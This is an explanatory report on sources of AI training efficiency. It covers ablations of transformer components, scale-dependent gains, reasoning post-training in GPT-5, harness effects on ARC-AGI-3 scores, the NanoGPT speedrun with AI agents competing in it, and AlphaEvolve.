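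Data quality may also matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to spare, so useless text harms it more. Patel and Han think a large model may learn more from a bigger collection, even if much of it is poor. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was low but did harm when there was enough compute. Most of the collections Patel and Han used were also selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text just by selecting from it. Synthetic data might overcome that limit, but the experiment didn't include it.

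### Removing one improvement at a time

Ho's 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They ran an ablation experiment, in which they trained a tiny model with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

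| Change | What it affects | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer, not after | Stability of training | 1.87 times |
| AdamW in place of simple gradient descent | How training adjusts the weights | 1.67 to 1.87 times |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU | A formula applied inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05 times |

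These gains are far too small to explain a factor of 22,000, and they overlap. The team undid four of the improvements at once to build a "retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern version about 3.5 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team compares undoing a single improvement to putting a Model T Ford engine in a modern car, which may then run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine. Undoing improvements one at a time can therefore make each one look more valuable than it is.

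Even after adding gains that other researchers had measured, the team could explain a factor of less than 100. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a similar pattern in a passage quoted in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). He says that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times.

### Improvements that grow with the training run

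Gundlach and colleagues accounted for most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. The LSTM needed about six times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

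The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. To measure the growth, the team fitted each design's results to the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is its floor, C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute brings the loss down towards the floor. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and only 0.067 for the LSTM. For the retro transformer it was 0.089, so later changes to the transformer design made little difference to the exponent.

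A small difference in the exponent can matter a great deal in a large run. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.055 with a new one. Let C be 1 at the scale where the two methods are equally good. To match the new method at C, a developer using the old one needs an amount of compute C′ such that

C′^−0.05 = C^−0.055

This gives C′ = C^1.1, so the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C = C^0.1.

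| Compute, relative to the scale where the methods are equal | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.5 times |
| 1 | 1 time (no gain) |
| 1,000 | 2 times |
| 1 million | 4 times |
| 1 billion | 8 times |
| 1 trillion | 16 times |

The same discovery can have the effect of using 16 times as much compute in a huge run and almost no effect in a small one. A researcher who tried it at a thousandth of the scale where the two methods are equal would need twice as much compute as with the old method, and might well abandon it. Leading developers have increased their training compute by a factor of about 4.2 a year. At that pace, C^0.1 grows by 15% a year, so their measured efficiency would keep rising even without any further discoveries.

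The team's other large improvement that depends on scale was a better way to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model only by using less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model bigger. With 100 times the compute, their rule would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 rule, named after a model called Chinchilla, would increase both about tenfold. The two rules work about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 2×10²³ FLOP the Chinchilla rule is nearly ten times as efficient.

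### Where the figure of 91% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2×10²³ FLOP, which they took as the frontier in 2025, and estimated that training at that scale had become 21,400 times as efficient as with an LSTM. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rule nearly 10. A factor of 21,400 is a little over 14 doublings, and these two changes account for about 13 of them, or 91%. All the other improvements together contributed a factor of about 2.5.

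The first version of the paper put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930 times, about a third of Ho's figure. A revised version lowered it to 3,360 times, of which scale-dependent improvements make up 88%.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, under a millionth of the compute at the assumed frontier. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in every version of this test, so their share is more reliable than the total.

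The comparison may be unfair to the LSTM because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and few have tried the same with LSTMs. Removing one standard technique from the LSTM lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so other adjustments might narrow the gap further. On the other hand, the largest models have used far more than 2×10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much and Grok 4 about 2,500 times as much, so if the curves hold, transformers have an even larger advantage in those runs.

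Some improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treated as fixed may also depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by passing each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. They assumed that this design doubled efficiency at any scale. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although their estimates differ, both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

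A team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. As Josephson describes, the team trained a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Adding layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention made training about 3.5 times as efficient. FlashAttention mainly saves time and doesn't reduce FLOP, so part of this gain may be in speed rather than compute. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving method now used in some large models, made no difference to training at this size.

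Josephson contrasts these results with the transformer, which other research suggests is equivalent to 10 to 50 times as much compute at large scale. Josephson estimates that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99% of all past gains. XLab's experiment gives this estimate only limited support because the team tested a small model and took the large-scale gains from published work.

The finding about scale is consistent with the experiment on data. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a single collection of text, so they couldn't measure the effect of better data on a model's abilities. One of the paper's co-authors makes this point in a comment on Millidge's essay. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they couldn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Both teams found that changes to the transformer itself brought only modest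 gains in small models.

### If training runs stopped growing

Scale-dependent improvements can make progress look steady even when nobody discovers a better method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. The developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, because the team assumes that gain is fixed. A laboratory that stopped enlarging its training runs would no longer get the 63% annual increase.

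Using the paper's first version, Forethought estimated that if developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months rather than every 7. Even this slower rate comes almost entirely from the invention of the transformer. The improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency about 2.5-fold over those eight years, or one doubling every six years.

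These figures matter for proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. One draft international agreement that Forethought discusses would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. If so, a run at the cap five years from now could match one that would take 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP today, so the drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms. If most efficiency gains depend on larger runs, the cap alone would work for longer.

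But a laboratory's stock of chips may be very large even if it is fixed. Such a laboratory would keep the full efficiency gain from transformers at its scale, and it could benefit immediately from a new scale-dependent method. Suppose the two methods in the worked example were equally good at 10¹⁵ FLOP. A laboratory that trained its models with 5×10²⁶ FLOP, as xAI did with Grok 4, would become about 15 times as efficient when it switched. It would miss only the further gains from larger runs. However, it would first have to notice the method, and the gain in a test run of 10²⁰ FLOP would be only about threefold.

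DeepSeek did a lot with limited but still substantial computing power. US export controls restricted its access to the best chips. According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. The methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

Readers of a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the Gundlach paper, disagreed about what the results meant for an intelligence explosion. One thought they made an explosion from software alone unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes had produced 91% of the gains, nobody could know what a third would do.

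Past progress can't settle the disagreement, because developers made it while their compute was growing. They had more reason to look for methods that would work well on next year's chips than for the best use of the chips they had. Forethought also suggests that each scale of compute may allow different improvements. If so, the number that researchers found with small runs is a poor guide to how many they could find with very large ones. Progress on a fixed stock of chips could then be slower or faster than a doubling every 13 months.

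Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before writing the Epoch AI review, though he doesn't rule it out. If large gains were easy to find without more training compute, he would expect researchers to have found more of them already. But he notes that AI models improved in the year before his review while training compute grew little. He thinks improved data probably explains this better than scale-dependent methods do, and such improvements may depend less on larger training runs.

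## GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra: gains outside the main training run

Two OpenAI models improved on earlier results without more training compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one program managing its memory and 99.9% with another, using the same weights.

Gains like these can have different causes. A developer may move compute from training to inference, so that the model needs less compute to train but more to run. A change may draw out an ability that the model already had but couldn't use. Or further training may give the model an ability it lacked. The scores alone don't show which of these happened, but the difference matters to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because moving compute to inference takes chips away from other work, and drawing out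 abilities is limited by what the model has already learned.

### Less training than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's engineers aimed for a tenfold jump in scale with GPT-4.5. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster of computers was big enough, so they had to spread the training over several. Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

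If OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have been much bigger than its predecessor, with pretraining compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But GPT-5 seems to have used only roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4. GPT-4.5 probably used only slightly less training compute than Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and judges that it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

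The evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 gained at least as much from its large amount of compute as expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. More pretraining still worked, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

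### Training on problems with checkable answers

That cheaper way was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, working through each one before giving an answer.
2. A checking program compares the answers with the known solution, or runs the model's code to see whether it works.
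3. The training software adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with many other problems.

The model succeeds more often when it checks its work or tries a second approach, so it learns to reason for longer before it answers. Developers call the result a reasoning model.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer that would once have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies between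 benchmarks.

This kind of training can make an existing ability more reliable or build a new one. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. If a computer can check the answers, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of finding a correct one. Reinforcement learning might give the model the same chance in a single attempt, but the model could already solve the problem. If the model never succeeds, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. It may still learn to solve the problem by training on easier ones first, which would give it an ability that extra attempts alone would not have provided.

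The longer reasoning also uses inference compute. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so a model a tenth the size can write ten times as many tokens for the same compute. GPT-5's smaller size may therefore have offset some or all of the extra compute used by its longer answers. We can't tell whether GPT-5 needs more compute per question than GPT-4.5 did without knowing the sizes of both models and the lengths of their answers. Its lower training compute is good evidence of a more efficient training method, but weaker evidence of a gain with inference compute held fixed.

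### Why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning requires a model to write an enormous number of attempts, and each attempt costs more with a bigger model. Lockwood lists a price of $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $15 for the older GPT-4o. At those prices, ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $15 million with GPT-4.5 and $1.5 million with GPT-4o. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its prices, but the ratio between the prices gives some idea of how much the costs differ.

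The techniques also needed more testing and more good training problems, and OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

The saving in compute could not last, because it depended on post-training being small relative to pretraining. By one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, the first tenfold increase raises the total from 101 to 110. The second raises it to 200 and the third to 1,100. After a year, further progress at the same pace would require multiplying the total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

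OpenAI and Nvidia have since disclosed details that fit this forecast. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, and the chips were of a newer generation. Astra's run could have used less total computing power than GPT-4.5's only if it was much shorter.

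Including experiments, GPT-5 probably cost at least as much to develop as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in all of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. OpenAI found a way to train a better model with less compute while its stock of chips was growing quickly, so this doesn't show that a laboratory with no new chips would have found it.

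### Earlier gains without expensive retraining

Before reasoning models, developers had found many ways to improve a model after pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed these methods and estimated the compute-equivalent gain from most of them. The estimates came from published results rather than new experiments. In each case, a small model with an improvement matched or beat a larger one without it, and the paper compared the compute used to train the two.

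| Improvement | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 times | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 times | None | 10 times |
| An agent program that explores and revises several solutions to a coding task | Over 10 times | None | 80 times |
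| Writing 100 solutions and having a second model choose the best | Over 26 times | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training that second model on every step of the reasoning | About 8 times | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 times | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually for a one-time cost of less than 1% of the original training cost. But some of the largest gains required a lot of inference compute. In one example, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion on school mathematics problems when a second model chose among the smaller model's solutions.

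The smaller version took much less compute to train but more to use. The method takes 200 times as much compute as a single answer from the small model, or about seven times as much as a single answer from the large one. If an answer is 200 tokens long, the small model's extra inference comes to about 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per problem. Training it instead of the large model saved about 3×10²³ FLOP, so the extra inference would use up the saving after roughly 700 million problems. This might never matter to a user with a few hard problems, but it would to a laboratory that ran millions of AI researchers all day.

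Better tools and better training examples come closer to a gain at fixed compute, because each answer still takes about the same amount of compute. But a tool such as a calculator helps only with certain tasks, and a developer can't teach the best existing model by having it imitate a better one, because none exists.

Davidson and colleagues also warn against relying on any single figure. By one calculation, fine-tuning on mathematical text and taking the most common of many answers improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as a 1.2-million-fold increase in training compute would. They consider some such estimates implausibly high. When extra compute barely raises a score, as with fast chess programs, even a small improvement can seem equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions helped as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute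 on a test of following instructions, but brought no gain on many other language tests.

Epoch AI's later estimate for reasoning training, tenfold in roughly the same unit, is well within the range of the 2023 estimates. Reasoning training also grew out of one of the methods in the table. Developers first asked models to work step by step and later trained them to do so.

### One model with two harnesses

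GPT-6 Astra provides a cleaner test because ARC Prize ran the same model in two ways and published both results on the day the model launched. ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation started by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, whose argument about Feynman's IQ appeared earlier. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar computer games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, chooses an action, sees what changes, and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

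The score depends on how many actions the player needs (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). If a typical successful human tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system finishes it in *a* actions, the system's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)². A system that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The score doesn't depend on how much calculation the system does between actions, so a high score could in principle come from a huge amount of inference compute.

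A language model can't play these games without other software, called a harness. The model produces text in response to the text it receives, and it has access only to what each new request contains. The harness sends the model the state of the game, carries out the action it chooses and determines what it will see in the next request. The harness can also give the model tools.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it also keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns and replaces a long conversation with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

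OpenAI had tested the effect of these features about five weeks earlier on a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two problems with the official harness. It discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square at most 42 grids would fit, and some levels take about 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

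Astra's results show the same pattern. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the costs per game are its total costs divided by the test's 55 games. The "effort" setting controls how much Astra reasons.

| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost per game | Adapter score | Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
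| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the high setting, the score rose from 54.8% to 99.9% while the cost fell by 54%. At every other setting, the cost fell by 34% to 60%.

Cost is an imperfect measure of compute, because part of the drop could come from a discount for text the model had already processed. But among the games Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. These games were probably easier than average, since Astra could solve them either way. ARC Prize didn't publish the number of tokens per game, but at the list prices in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*,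 $342 would buy about 7 million tokens of output or 34 million of input.

The better score therefore came with no more training compute and apparently less inference compute. More reasoning could not have replaced the change of harness, at least within the range that ARC Prize tested. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so the gain also can't sensibly be stated as a multiple of inference compute.

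Extra reasoning does help in other tests. On an index of knowledge work, coding and science compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Astra scores 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at max. Unlike the change of harness, this improvement comes from more computation per question.

### An ability Astra already had

Astra's weights didn't change between the two runs, and the adapter contained no advice about the games, so the extra points must have come mostly from abilities Astra already had. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation becomes too long. The Standard harness discards that reasoning, so part of the gain came from removing a handicap, which can happen only once.

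ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives models from different companies the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a future AI system with general human-level ability should be able to manage with its own notes. Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. But in a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

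His distinction matters because a specialised harness can contain its designers' solutions. ARC Prize published one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build more general harnesses around three public games and tested these on the others. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Better software can reveal a great deal of a model's ability, but only when the model and the strategy suit the task.

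Changing the model also made a large difference. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Sol reached only 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its conversation was summarised, and that was on the easier public games. Astra seems to have taken better notes. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, so we can't count this as an improvement made without more compute.

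A more elaborate harness might have improved the older models' results. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to an agent system with a permanent memory and a supervising program that steps in when the agent gets stuck. The agent completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test. But that test used harder, private games and a different effort setting, and NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its system. NVIDIA also gave no figures for cost or tokens, so the agent may have used far more inference compute.

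The benchmark can't measure much more progress of this kind. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% in October and November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100%. But the cost can still fall. Astra's best run cost $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, not counting bonuses.

### From harness to model

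People wrote the harnesses in these tests, but Astra could also build some of its own software. In another ARC Prize test, it could run code in a sandbox, and it wrote tools for each game as it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others to handle combat and predict how the guards would move. The tools improved Astra's performance without changing its weights, a small form of self-improvement. But they were specific to each game, so writing them didn't make Astra better at building tools for the next one.

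Useful ideas can also pass from a harness into a model, as *ARC-AGI-3* describes for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers outside OpenAI first produced it by changing the instructions to GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea and built it into o1, its first reasoning model. The foundation expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. A laboratory with no new chips could use such an idea in a harness almost immediately, but to build it into the next model it would need compute for training and for the experiments that make the training work.

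## Faster training on fixed chips, by people and by AI systems

A laboratory that can't buy more chips can still try to train each model faster on the chips it has. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete publicly to train a small language model in the least time on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since everyone uses the same kind of machine, the records show how much time better methods and code can save.

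The AI researcher Keller Jordan hosts the contest and keeps its rules and early records in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text, meaning it typically gives the right next token a probability of about 3.8%. Contestants can change almost anything except the text, and they must repeat the run often enough to rule out luck. They started from a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained in 45 minutes.

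By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, about 31 times as fast, according to METR (2026). A later human record of 79.7 seconds, reported in BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, raises the total speed-up to about 34 times.

### An optimizer, a new connection and a faster kernel

In October 2024 a new optimizer called Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An optimizer is the part of a training program that decides how to change the weights after each batch of text. Muon works like this:

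1. The program calculates a gradient for each grid of weights, which shows what change would reduce the loss fastest.
2. It combines the gradient with earlier ones, to smooth out the accidents of a single batch.
3. It treats the result as a mixture of separate patterns of change, some much stronger than others.
4. It brings all the patterns to roughly the same strength and then changes the weights.

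Without the last step, a few strong patterns would dominate and the model might learn the weaker ones slowly. Separating the patterns exactly would take too long, so Muon applies a short formula five times. Each time, a pattern of strength x becomes

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Pattern strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.77 and 0.71, so the fivefold difference almost disappears. Jordan reports that models trained with Muon learned about 1.5 times as much from the same text, and that Muon added less than 2% to the running time.

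A month later, contestants changed the model's design. A transformer processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The contestants added connections that carry the original representation of a token directly to later layers, so the earlier layers don't have to preserve it. Together with two other changes, this cut the record from 10.8 to 8.2 minutes.

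Contestants have also written faster kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to do a single operation. Muon repeatedly multiplies a grid of numbers by a copy of itself with the rows and columns swapped. The result is symmetrical, so the number in row 3, column 8 is the same as the one in row 8, column 3. An ordinary kernel calculates both, but the new one calculates about half of the grid and copies the rest. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that this saved about one second from a run of less than three minutes.

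Muon and the extra connections help the model learn from less text, while the new kernel computes the same result faster. Until early 2025, almost all the gains came from learning from less text. By then, contestants had cut the training text nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, and the training time 15-fold.

### Slower gains after the first eight months

The record fell very quickly at first, then hardly moved for about half a year, and then began to fall again.

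| Period | Record at start and end | Speed-up | Time to halve the record at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.99 minutes | 15 times | 2 months |
| February to July 2025 | About 3 minutes throughout | Almost none | – |
| July to about October 2025 | About 2.9 to 2.3 minutes | 1.25 times | 9 months |
| About October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.3 to 1.43 minutes | 1.6 times | 8 months |

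The average gain in training speed per record shrank even more, from about 15% between the first record and the twentieth to about 1.3% over the next 57.

Part of the early progress came from adopting existing ideas. METR classified every record by where its main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from published papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed only 1.6. Muon was the only invention behind the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records came from inventions. A leading laboratory has probably already adopted the best published ideas, so the slower pace since 2025 is a better guide to what it could achieve.

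The records leave out failed attempts and the hours that contestants worked, so they don't show whether good ideas became scarcer or people spent less time looking for them. But progress resumed in late 2025, which is a reason not to treat a few months without a new record as evidence of a limit.

### What carried over to larger models

An improvement found on a model with 124 million weights is useful to a laboratory only if it also works on much larger models. Muon does work on larger models. METR notes that developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models thousands of times larger than the contest's model.

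Jordan also used the contest's October 2024 methods to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train, while Karpathy's version had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The same methods had made training about 3.5 times as fast on the small model, which means much of the gain remained when the model was 12 times as large. The comparison is rough because the two gains were measured from different starting points and with different tests.

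Karpathy later added many of the contest's improvements to nanochat, his program for training small chat models. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he reported that a model trained in about three hours for $73 beat the largest GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI's original run took a week and cost about $43,000. Cheaper and faster chips account for part of that 600-fold saving, so it doesn't measure progress on fixed hardware.

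Other changes may be useful only in the contest. Jordan expects some to fail in larger models, particularly those that restrict what the network can do, such as a cap on how confident its predictions can be. The contest also rewards quick gains at one small model size, so contestants could easily miss an improvement that depends on scale.

### AI agents enter the contest

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even reproducing improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to produce the improvement that led to the next. Some runs included a hint, such as an outline of the new code or a description like one in a research paper.

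If the old record was 10.8 minutes and the next was 8.2, an agent that reached 9.5 minutes had recovered half of the improvement. Even with detailed hints, the best agents recovered less than half of the improvement on average. The test required agents to carry out a known idea, which is usually much easier than coming up with one.

Within a year, agents were helping to set records. METR counted four records up to March 2026 credited jointly to an AI system and a person. One system, Station, found that the training program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged all four AI contributions fairly shallow, but no shallower than many recent human ones. METR couldn't tell how much the people had guided the agents, how often the agents had failed, or how much compute they had used.

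Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, has published more about its agents' attempts. It used another track of the contest, in which the model and data are fixed and contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. In *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), company researcher Elie Bakouch explains that this track rewards better methods rather than faster programs. But an optimizer can do more arithmetic in each step, so fewer steps don't always mean less compute.

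Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked for about two weeks, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. It did so by combining and adjusting methods people had recently published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting point. The agents weren't fully independent, as staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on their work.

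In the search, the agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time, to save 2% of the steps. If every step took the same compute, someone would have to train the small model another 500,000 times to save as much compute as the search used. But if the method also works on large models, a 2% saving on a run the size of Grok 4's would be 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 200 times the most compute the search could have used, which is about 5×10²² FLOP with the chips at top speed.

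*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes how Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access in August 2026. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
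| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after a day. But the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be noise. Most models proposed similar improvements, but the best ones tested them more carefully. They repeated an experiment when the result was unclear and went back to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run or a bug in their own code.

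Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and only 284 more in the following week or so. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. They may have learned about many of the human contestants' ideas during training, even though they couldn't look them up.

The company Recursive says its AI system has beaten the human record on the original track. BestHub gives the system's time as 77.5 seconds, 2.2 seconds faster than the best human entry. That is a real change from 2025, when agents struggled to repeat known improvements, but the gain is less than 3%.

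### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs in a similar way. An engineer gives it a working program and an automatic test that scores each new version. It then repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
2. The system runs the changed programs and scores them.
3. It keeps the promising ones.
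4. The language model uses these as the starting point for more changes.

The language model can make many bad suggestions, because the test filters them out. But the loop works only when a computer can score the result fairly quickly. If the test omits something important, the system may improve the score while making the program worse.

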